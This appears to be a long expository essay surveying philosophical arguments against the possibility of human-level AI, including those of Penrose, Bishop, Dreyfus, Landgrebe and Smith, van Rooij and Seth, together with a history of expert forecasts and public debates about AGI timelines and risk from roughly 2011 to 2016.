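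1. If a mathematician's reasoning were the running of a program, some formal system F would prove exactly what she is able to establish.
2. If F is consistent, F cannot prove G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So her reasoning is not the running of that program, or of any other.

The usual reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that she cannot see that G is true unless she knows that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove this conditional as well as she can. To get further than the machine, she would have to establish that all of her own reasoning is consistent, because F contains everything she could ever establish.

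Nobody has shown that human reasoning is consistent, and there is some evidence that it isn't. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. Lucas answered that people who find a contradiction correct it, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. But a programmer can write a program that also withdraws its claims when they conflict. Such a program would make mistakes and learn from them, as mathematicians do, and Gödel's theorem would give people no advantage over it.

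In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew the more modest conclusion that we may be machines but cannot find out which program we are running. Penrose tried to avoid the objection in 1994 with a more elaborate argument, in which a mathematician supposes that she is F and that her methods are sound, and derives a contradiction. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, replied that assuming a reasoner can be certain of its own soundness already leads to a contradiction, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. It is therefore more natural to give up that assumption than the assumption that the mathematician is F.

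If the Gödel argument worked, it would only slightly limit what computers can do. A machine that could not establish the truth of certain statements about its own program might still prove every theorem in the textbooks, practise medicine and run a company. The argument also would not rule out every artificial mind. Penrose thought the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, so engineers might one day build a device that uses them too.

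### Consciousness in a rock

Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, University of London, combined these arguments with one of his own. In December 2014, Stephen Hawking had warned that machines might redesign themselves and supersede humanity. Bishop replied in a short paper, *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, that computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight, citing Searle for understanding and Penrose for insight. He later set out the case at greater length in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*.

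His own argument, "Dancing with Pixies", concerns consciousness. It begins by supposing that a computer-controlled robot has a conscious sensation because of the program it is running. Once we fix the robot's input, the program goes through a definite series of states, say A, B, A, C. Over the same few seconds, a rock also goes through a series of physical states, because heat and other outside influences are always changing it slightly. Call them r1, r2, r3 and r4. We can now decide that r1 and r3 both count as A, that r2 counts as B, and that r4 counts as C. On this reading, the rock has gone through A, B, A, C as well. The argument continues:

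1. If going through a program's states is enough for a sensation, anything that goes through them has the sensation.
2. With a suitable reading, a rock or a cup of tea goes through the states of any such run.
3. So if the robot is conscious because of its program, there are countless conscious sensations in rocks and cups of tea.
4. There are not, so the robot is not conscious because of its program.

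Putnam had claimed that every open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. Bishop needed only the weaker claim that such a system matches one run of the automaton, on one input, for a limited time.

Chalmers objected that matching one run does not amount to running the program. If the robot's camera had shown it something else, the program would have taken it through different states. Nothing similar is true of the rock, which matches the program only because somebody worked out the list afterwards. Bishop replied that an engineer could remove every part of the program that the robot will not use during a particular run, without changing anything that actually happens in the robot. It would be strange, he argued, if the robot lost its sensations because of a change in what it would have done in circumstances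 that never arose.

This is a problem for people who believe that a program produces consciousness. They can reply that the causal connections between states matter, and that even the stripped-down robot has more of these than a list of readings imposed on a rock. They can also accept panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere. Bishop considers panpsychism absurd given what we know of physics, but some philosophers take it seriously.

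Even if Dancing with Pixies and the Chinese room argument succeed, they don't show any limit on a machine's performance. Of the three arguments, only the Gödel argument bears on what computers can do. Yet Bishop concluded that AI would never match some broader aspects of human mentality, and that a person working with an AI would always be more powerful than the AI alone. The second claim was true of chess for some years, when teams of people and computers could beat computers playing alone, but a human partner is now generally thought to add little. To support his conclusions, Bishop would need an argument that understanding or consciousness affects performance.

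### Rules and skill

Hubert Dreyfus did argue about results. A philosopher at Berkeley, he had criticised AI since the 1960s, most famously in *What Computers Can't Do*, published in 1972. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A conventional AI program works by applying explicit rules to explicit facts.
2. Skilled people mostly do not work this way, and nobody can put all of their know-how into rules and facts.
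3. So a conventional AI program cannot match skilled people across everyday life.

Dreyfus pointed out that a learner driver may change gear at a particular speed because an instructor told her to, while an experienced driver changes gear when the situation calls for it. Rules also need further rules for when to apply them. "Slow down if someone is standing by the road" needs an exception for a man waiting for a bus, and that exception fails if the man is drunk. Dreyfus thought that people avoid an endless series of exceptions because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things stand out as important.

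Alan Turing had anticipated part of this in 1950, when he noted that we cannot write down rules for what a person should do in every situation, but that a person's behaviour might still obey laws they don't know. A computer could follow such laws if someone discovered them. Dreyfus could agree, because he was criticising the rules about restaurants and traffic that AI researchers were trying to write, not laws about how neurons work. His criticism of their programs held up well, and by 2015 few researchers expected to reach general intelligence by writing down everything people know.

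Dreyfus's original objection applies less well to systems that learn. AlphaGo, which learned from examples to recognise promising moves, is much closer to his description of an expert than the programs he had in mind were. Dreyfus acknowledged that neural networks avoided this objection, but then argued that a network would also have to generalise from its examples as people do. Many generalisations fit any set of examples, and he believed a machine would choose the ones we find appropriate only if it shared our needs and had a body like ours.

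Dreyfus predicted that neural networks would generalise in ways people do not, and in 2015 there was some evidence for this. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found that they could make an image-recognition network give the wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for people to see. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on other images. Bishop cited the finding in support of Searle, but it fits Dreyfus's argument better, because Searle's does not depend on whether networks make such mistakes.

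The large language models of the 2020s count against the strong version of Dreyfus's claim. They have no bodies, yet they usually pick out what matters in a conversation, even in situations nobody described to them in advance. Dreyfus might have said that they get this ability from text written by people with bodies. That is plausible, but it would mean a machine can acquire much of our sense of what matters without sharing our way of life. His view is more convincing for physical skills, which have been harder for robots to learn.

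Dreyfus also warned against what he called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that early success on a simple problem is progress toward solving the whole problem. In Bishop's version, a monkey that climbs a tree gets a little closer to the moon but will never reach it by climbing trees. The comparison is a useful warning against extrapolation, but it doesn't show that a particular method will fail. To conclude that, we would already have to know that the method, like climbing trees, can't reach the goal.

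### Evolution and brain emulation

Refuting arguments for impossibility does not show that human-level AI is possible. Chalmers offered a positive case in a 2010 paper on the singularity, the idea that machines might improve themselves until they far surpassed us. He meant by human-level AI a system at least as intelligent as an ordinary person, and was concerned with its behaviour rather than its consciousness. One of his arguments is about evolution:

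1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could produce it, so can we, before long.
3. So, unless something prevents us, there will be human-level AI before long.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries. The possible obstacles included disasters and a decision not to build such machines. The argument is plausible because evolution is a blind process and engineers can plan ahead. But evolution also produced the living cell, which nobody has yet built from scratch, and evolution had billions of years and a whole planet of organisms. We also can't infer from our own existence that intelligence evolves easily, because if it had evolved on only one planet in a billion, we would still find ourselves on that planet. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that a physical process can produce intelligence, but much weaker reason to think that people will find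 one within centuries.

His other argument is about emulation, which means copying the working of a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, unless something prevents us, there will be human-level AI before long.

Searle agreed that the brain is a machine, and Penrose's proposal about unknown physics is compatible with that. The claim that emulating the brain would give us AI is also fairly safe if we judge by behaviour, although the emulation would need a real or simulated body. Most of the doubt is about whether we will be able to emulate a brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and in 2015 nobody could yet reproduce in a computer all the behaviour of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302. Scientists had published a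 nearly complete map of the worm's neurons in 1986, but such a map shows only which neurons are connected, not how strongly each influences the others or how that changes.

Besides emulation, Chalmers argued that a machine might acquire human abilities by learning or through an artificial version of evolution, in which case nobody would need to understand the brain. There are two later arguments against these routes. One is that nobody could model a brain, and the other is that a machine could not learn human behaviour from examples.

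### Can anyone model a brain?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that mathematics cannot describe human intelligence well enough for anyone to build it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructed the argument, which in shortened form is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
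2. The brain is a complex system.
3. Nobody can make a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of a complex system.
4. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

A complex system, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, and depends on context. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they rely most on the claim that such systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

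They illustrated the idea with a gamble devised by Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5 per cent a round, because the mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, the expected holding after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 50p. Predicting a particular player's result from the average would usually be badly wrong.

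Machine learning has a related problem. A system that does well on its training examples will do well later only if the later cases resemble them. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no sample is ever adequate, because human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing. This is a good reason to expect mistakes, but people also learn from a limited sample of a changing world, and they manage well enough to count as intelligent. The gamble doesn't support the stronger claim that nobody can model complex systems, since we can calculate everything about it with school mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, so they need some other reason to think that those systems can't be modelled.

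Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university in Buffalo, made two main objections. The first is that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics. They wrote that complex systems do not fit any *known* type of model, so somebody might still invent one that does. The second is that they came close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively, in which case they can't simply assume that the brain is one. Rapaport added that a textbook on complex systems they cited in support describes such systems as algorithmic.

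Rapaport's other objection is that AGI does not require a perfect copy of anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith demanded that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable. A car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. Human intelligence also varies, and a machine only has to fall within the human range. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the steps by which a person does something, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Many AI researchers want only simulation, so they don't need to emulate the brain.

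Some physicists believe that a suitable computer could simulate any finite physical system, including the brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one of its possible histories and would not predict how an open environment behaves. They deny that their view involves anything non-physical.

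The argument about measurement is strong if an emulation has to copy every particle, but much weaker if copying neurons and their connections is enough. Scientists do not yet know what level of detail matters. The argument about prediction sets too high a standard. A weather model cannot predict where it will rain in two months, but it can produce realistic storms. Similarly, an emulated brain might soon diverge from the original and still think as well as a person, who also lives through one course of events without being able to predict it.

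Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence that machines are becoming more general. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some models could reproduce reference solutions they had probably seen in training. Scores can therefore be too high because models memorised solutions, or too low because the tests reject correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith are right that a benchmark score is not the same as an ability, but unreliable tests cannot show that the ability is impossible.

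Their argument concerns capable machines, but it would also exclude a conscious machine that emulated a brain. As it stands, it shows that an exact emulation would be extraordinarily difficult, but it does not rule out every other approach.

### Can a machine learn human behaviour from examples?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is intractable, meaning that the time or data it needs grows so fast that nobody could do it in practice. If a method has to double its work for every extra bit in the description of a situation, 20 bits take about a million steps and 100 bits take about 10³⁰. They accepted that cognition is a form of computation, so they did not dispute that AGI is possible in principle. They wanted to refute the claim that machine learning will inevitably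 produce it soon.

They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that does at least slightly better than chance:

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here s is a situation described in n bits, drawn from the distribution 𝒟 of situations and human behaviour. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The program has to beat that by a margin ε, which can shrink as the descriptions of situations get longer, but not too quickly. Dr. Ingenia is allowed to fail on some of her attempts.

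The proof uses a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody receives examples that pair strings of bits with an answer of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program always gives the right answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable in general. Van Rooij and colleagues then argued as follows:

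1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the program it produces on new examples.
3. If the program does better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts all fail, there almost certainly isn't one.
4. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia has no fast learning method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that the method was supposed to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to examples that may have nothing to do with people. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on these other examples. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern an efficient process might generate, which computer scientists had known in broad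 terms since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns too hard to learn.

Guerzhoy pointed out that the same proof would also imply that no machine can learn to predict the labels of ImageNet photographs, which networks had already learned to do, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Photographs have a structure that some networks are well suited to learn, and human behaviour has a great deal of structure too. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules of chess.

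Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes patterns of every kind. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, since they usually need pen and paper, and learning becomes easier if the examples include the written steps. If a person encodes messages with a secret random key, no machine could learn to predict the result without the key, but nobody would call the machine unintelligent for failing.

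A 1992 result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest can cause similar confusion. They showed that even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit, deciding whether any weights will classify a set of examples correctly is among the hardest problems in the class NP. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that this result concerns the worst case, so practical cases are not all hard. It also notes that training won't necessarily find suitable weights just because they exist. Advocates of machine learning therefore can't assume that a large enough network will learn to behave like a person.

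Guerzhoy claims to have shown only that the proof fails, not that machines can learn human-like behaviour. Even a correct proof would have no bearing on consciousness, and would not rule out machines that do human jobs in ways no person would. Chess computers, for example, play better than grandmasters, often with moves unlike a grandmaster's.

### Simulated brains and consciousness

Suppose that engineers did emulate a brain, and that it talked and worked as well as the person they had copied. It might still feel nothing. Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay that won a prize in 2025, argues that this is likely. Anil Seth is a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, and his case can be put in three steps:

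1. A digital computer is conscious only if carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness.
2. Consciousness probably depends on features of living brains that are not computations.
3. So digital computers are probably not conscious, however well they perform.

Seth's evidence comes from how brains differ from computers. The same software can run on different computers, but a brain has no clear line between software and hardware. For example, some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away their own metabolic waste. An algorithm also stays the same whether its steps take a microsecond or a million years, while a brain has to keep its body alive in real time. Seth also suggests that emotions and moods come from the brain's predictions about the state of the body, which would tie consciousness closely to life.

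Seth uses these facts against a thought experiment of Chalmers's, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon devices that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so it seems odd to suppose that her consciousness fades or suddenly stops. Seth replies that no silicon device could do exactly the same job, since it would also need a neuron's metabolism. He may well be right about a perfect replacement. But people lose neurons throughout their lives without losing consciousness, so the replacement may not have to be perfect, and Chalmers was asking what would follow if it worked.

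Seth also argues, as Searle did in 1980, that simulating something is different from producing it. Just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, a simulated brain need not be conscious. However, a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so the comparison with rain helps only if we already think consciousness is more like rain than like arithmetic. Seth acknowledges that a simulated brain would be conscious if consciousness is a matter of computation, that he has no decisive argument that it isn't, and that his own view is held by a minority.

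None of this limits what a machine can do, unless Smart was right that intelligence needs consciousness. Seth separates the two and thinks AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways. Mathematicians could check and use a proof written by a simulated mathematician, whether or not the simulation felt anything while writing it.

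## What leading researchers said about how far away it was

Most of the well-known AI researchers who discussed general intelligence around 2015 thought somebody would eventually build it. Their guesses about when ranged from the 2020s to several centuries later, although they had all seen the same game-playing programs and image recognisers. They disagreed mainly about whether the methods behind those systems would keep improving until they became general, or whether researchers lacked ideas that might take a very long time to find.

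### Centuries away

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014, reprinted by Robohub from his company's blog) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI appearing in the next few hundred years. He accepted that deep learning was making real progress. But a network that can pick out pictures of cats, he wrote, doesn't know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it has no goals of its own.

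Brooks's example was the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from his previous company. It finds its way around rearranged furniture, avoids stairs and circles over a dirty patch until it no longer detects the sound of dirt in its suction system. But it has no concept of people, and it treats a person in its path like any other obstacle. Connecting it to knowledge of the world like Watson's would have been enormously difficult, and Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying.

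Brooks did not expect faster computers to solve the problem. People had been building winged aircraft for over a century, but engineers at MIT had only recently got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Computers helped, but the engineers also had to work out the mathematics of stalling. Brooks thought that a machine able to outwit people would need a direct understanding of the world, skilful hands and a deep knowledge of human beings, and that each of these was much harder than landing on a branch. He concluded that building such a machine would most likely take centuries.

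The aircraft example shows that more computing power may not be enough to solve a problem, but we can't infer from it how many such problems remain or how long each will take. Brooks wrote that the time scale was "a completely open question" and that people who predicted dates were just guessing, so it's hard to see how he could rule out trouble for hundreds of years. He was also describing a machine with its own intentions, which AGI in Gubrud's sense doesn't need.

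In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), Brooks gave a better argument about why people overestimate AI. He warned, as Davis had about school exams, against judging a machine's general competence from its performance at one task. A 2015 program might correctly caption a photograph of people playing frisbee but be unable to tell whether people eat frisbees, a question today's language models can answer.

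Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People might have to deal with that one day, but they had not even landed there yet. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying that such AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, and that he didn't know. In an interview that Ciencia en Canoa (2015) reposted, he said it would need a technology nobody had heard of yet, and that he didn't know what would happen even five years ahead.

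Ng gave a technical reason in his Quora answer *Is AI an existential threat to humanity*, which was that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answers. People usually have to supply those answers, which limits what the program can learn. Most commercial systems in 2015 did learn this way, though DQN had learned to play Atari games without being shown the right moves. Large language models have since acquired most of their abilities by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which nobody had to label.

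Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, gave no date. He said in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014) that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time". A year later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, he objected to forecasts that simply extend an exponential curve. The early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential, so progress that seems to be accelerating may level off when it meets a physical or economic limit. He also thought researchers had no good method for unsupervised learning, which children use to learn how objects behave, mostly by watching them.

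LeCun also worried about hype. In a passage from the same interview, reproduced in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said that AI had gone through several "winters" because people claimed things they could not deliver. In an AI winter, funders lose interest and research slows.

### Would progress run away?

The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, who is sometimes grouped with these sceptics, doubted that machines would bring about a singularity by improving themselves faster and faster (Walsh, 2016, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*). Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, pointed out that Walsh did not deny that AI would become superhuman. Walsh's arguments were about the singularity rather than how far away AGI was, so someone could accept them all and still expect AGI within ten years.

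Walsh began by quibbling that many people who predict a "singularity" argue only for exponential growth, which never produces one in the mathematical sense. An exponential such as 2ᵗ grows quickly but is finite at every t. The function 1/(1 − t) does have a singularity, at t = 1. It reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and has no finite value at t = 1.

One of Walsh's six arguments is that faster computers alone will not produce superhuman intelligence, just as speeding up a dog's thinking will never let it beat a decent chess player. Another is that improvements may bring diminishing returns. If a machine starts with an intelligence of 100 on some scale, gains 50 points from its first redesign, and gains half as much from each later redesign as from the one before, it can keep improving forever without reaching 200. Walsh also doubted that anything special happens at the human level,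 where believers in runaway self-improvement often expect it to begin.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) collects some replies. A machine might develop better ways of representing problems as well as think faster, and so avoid the dog's difficulty. The human level might matter because it is roughly where a machine could begin to do AI research. These replies show how a runaway process could happen, but not how quickly returns would diminish. A year before Walsh, Yampolskiy had made similar arguments. He also presented the evidence on the other side, and leaned towards thinking that the singularity would happen.

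### Within decades

Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known early date. He first predicted in 1999 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he later put the singularity at about 2045. He relied on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. He expected brain research to progress similarly and to supply ideas for the software.

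Shane Legg gave a similar date. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes him as expecting an AI boom around 2020 and human-level AI in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". In 2011 he put the chance of human-level AI at 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. He later explained that he had expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would make learning algorithms that could use them increasingly valuable. Unlike Kurzweil's forecast, his did not depend on anybody working out in detail how the brain functions.

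Ben Goertzel thought the date depended largely on effort. In 2006 he gave a talk titled "Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really, Really Try". He believed that researchers already had most of the components they needed, and that a well-funded team could make them work together. Nobody funded his OpenCog project on the scale he wanted, so he could not test it. He was also seeking funding, which gave him a reason to believe the prediction whether or not it was true.

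Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that experts' estimates gave too little probability to late dates. A 10 per cent chance of no human-level machine by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low to him. He was more confident that superintelligence would arrive eventually, because there were several ways to reach it. If programmers failed to build it directly, someone might emulate a brain. Having several routes is a good reason to expect eventual success, but it does little to help predict the date if every route is long.

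### Paul Allen and Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil's timetable led to one of the more detailed public arguments about how far away human-level AI was. In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They granted that a singularity might happen one day but did not expect it by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument as a series of premises, which in shortened form are:

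1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get this software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. None of these is likely by 2045.
4. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone would understand the brain in time because of what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), Allen and Greaves wrote that the closer we look at the brain, the more variation we find among its neurons. On this view, better tools and more scientists need not speed up the work, because it gets harder as it advances. Important discoveries also come irregularly. For example, nobody could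 have predicted when scientists would find out that connections between neurons strengthen with use.

Allen and Greaves argued that copying a brain would not avoid the problem. They compared a brain scan to a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, which is not enough to simulate flight without knowing how the parts work together. They thought that creating intelligence from scratch would also run into the complexity brake, and that AI research showed no sign of exponential progress.

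Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining first that Allen did not seem to have read his book. Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and could stop holding at any time. Kurzweil compared it to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable, and he thought the same was true of individual inventions and overall technical progress. He also argued that when one technology reached its limits, people found another, as they did when vacuum tubes could not get any smaller. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces passages from both sides.

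Kurzweil's comparison with gases is weak. Physicists can derive a gas's behaviour from the random motion of an enormous number of molecules. Inventors are far fewer, and they copy each other, compete for the same money and get stuck on the same problems. Kurzweil had found a regular trend in a long run of past data, which is some evidence about the next few years, but he had no comparable derivation to show that the trend must continue.

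On software, Kurzweil cited a 2010 report to the US president about a production-planning problem. Solving it would have taken 82 years with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute by 2003. Of this roughly 43-million-fold improvement, a factor of about 1,000 came from faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 from better algorithms. The example shows that software can improve quickly too. But researchers already knew what counted as a solution to the planning problem and had a method that would eventually find one, while nobody in 2011 had even a slow method for achieving general intelligence.

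Kurzweil took Allen to be saying that every circuit in the brain has its own design. He replied that a description of such a brain would need hundreds of trillions of bytes, but the design has to fit in our DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which takes 2 bits to record, so it holds about 750 million bytes. Kurzweil thought that removing repetition would reduce this to tens of millions. A design that small can produce the brain's 100 trillion connections only by reusing the same patterns. He granted that experience adds a great deal of information, but a machine can learn from experience too.

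This shows that the brain's initial design is much simpler than the adult brain, but not that the design is easy to find or understand. A few lines of code can produce a pattern so complicated that someone who saw only the pattern might never work out the code. Cells also use a great deal of chemistry to interpret the genome, and scientists would have to understand much of that chemistry to get from the DNA to a working brain. Allen and Greaves could therefore accept Kurzweil's figure and still believe in the complexity brake.

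The weaker part of their case is the claim that advanced software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Evolution, to which Chalmers had appealed, produced human intelligence without such an understanding. Kurzweil replied that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. Deep learning has since supported him, since engineers trained large language models without first discovering how people use language, and still do not fully understand how the trained models work. Any slowing effect of the complexity brake has been much smaller in AI than in brain science.

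AI Impacts concluded that the argument was too qualitative to settle the date. Neither side had a measure of how fast the field was progressing or how far it had to go, and we would need both to say whether slow progress would reach a distant goal by 2045.

### Preparing without a date

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, thought people should prepare for strong AI even though nobody knew when it would arrive. He believed AI was likely to succeed, and that success without precautions would bring huge risks as well as huge benefits. To people who saw no conceivable risk for centuries, he replied that in September 1933 Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms.

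The story shows that a leading expert can be wrong about what is impossible, though Russell chose an especially striking case. A working reactor also took nine more years to build, so there was some time to prepare even after the crucial idea. Russell later answered Ng's comparison more directly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). If people were already planning to move to Mars, he wrote, it would be reasonable to ask what they would breathe on arrival. The reply is fair if AI researchers are trying to build general intelligence, as some of them were. Ng's stronger point was that nobody knew how to work on the problem productively so far ahead. That is a claim about research methods, so it could be true even if AGI were near.

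In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico. The letter called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and said they must do what we want them to do. An accompanying document listed research topics, from legal responsibility for accidents with self-driving cars to ways of keeping control of much more capable systems. The letter gave no date for human-level AI, so people with very different expectations about timing could sign it. The signatories included Russell, Hawking, Musk, LeCun, and Legg and his DeepMind co-founders.

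### What institutions said

In October 2015 Thomas Dietterich, president of the main American AI society, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, a past president, published "Rise of Concerns about AI" in *Communications of the ACM*. They doubted that machines would suddenly improve themselves without limit, because the theory of computation suggests that many learning and reasoning problems are too hard for any algorithm to solve quickly. They still wanted researchers to study how people might lose control of AI, even if the risk was very small and far in the future. But they considered other problems more urgent, including software errors, cyberattacks and machines that follow instructions too literally.

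In December 2015, OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit research company, with Elon Musk among its backers. Its founders described existing AI systems as impressive but narrow. They expected researchers to keep removing these limitations until, "in the extreme case", machines matched people at virtually every intellectual task. They wrote that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, and they saw this uncertainty as a reason to have a well-intentioned research institution ready.

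Two reports in 2016 were more reassuring. In September the first panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study said it had found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, and the panel thought nobody was likely to in the near future. The panel was mainly considering life in a typical North American city in 2030, not forecasting the rest of the century. In October a White House report on AI endorsed what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive for at least decades.

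These statements are not fully independent, because Horvitz had started the Stanford study, co-written the October 2015 article and signed the open letter. They are also compatible. A person could accept that AGI was decades away, that nobody could predict the year it would arrive and that some researchers should start work on safety.

### How divided the researchers were

Newspapers and magazines often presented the subject as a fight, commonly between famous outsiders who were frightened of AI and people who built it and were not. Motherboard set Musk and Hawking against Brooks and called his essay an "internet suplex", after a wrestling throw. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, put one camp "in this corner of the ring" and the other in the opposite corner. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute, who had polled AI experts about superintelligence,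 was placed among those calming people down.

In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander set out to correct this story in a Slate Star Codex post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He collected statements from researchers who took the risk seriously or expected a singularity fairly soon. Besides Russell and Legg, his list included Marcus Hutter, co-author of the formula for universal intelligence, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the kind of learning DQN used. Sutton had said there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of his audience. David McAllester, also on the list, thought no one could really predict the date. He recalled that John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, used to say it would take between five and five hundred years.

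Alexander said he required each person to be a full professor at a good university with highly cited papers, or a well-respected scientist in industry, and to have made several strong statements about a near-term singularity or extreme risk. Two of the twelve, Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, were long dead. He offered the list as an answer to articles that kept quoting the same few sceptics, and asked readers to correct it. A few names are enough to refute the claim that no real AI researcher was worried, but the list cannot show what proportion were, because he left out everyone who was not.

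His better evidence that the press exaggerated the split was what the sceptics themselves said. LeCun said that an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, but that people still needed to think about it and set up ethics panels, as biologists had done before genetic engineering became common. Horvitz, another researcher whom reporters quoted to reassure readers, thought that even a small chance of some of these scenarios justified time and effort. According to Fortune (2016), Ng did not object to committees studying the problem but didn't want to be on one. The people who worried about AI mostly agreed that no machine was close to human-level intelligence, and did not want to ban research.

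Sceptics and those worried about AI disagreed about when to start preparing for human-level AI, partly because they disagreed about when it would arrive. Legg expected it within about ten years, while Brooks thought the next thirty would bring machines with, at best, the intentions of a lizard. If Brooks was right, waiting would do little harm. Alexander therefore went too far in concluding that the two sides differed about when to prepare and not about when human-level AI would arrive. He was right that few sceptics opposed all safety research and that few of those worried thought disaster was close.

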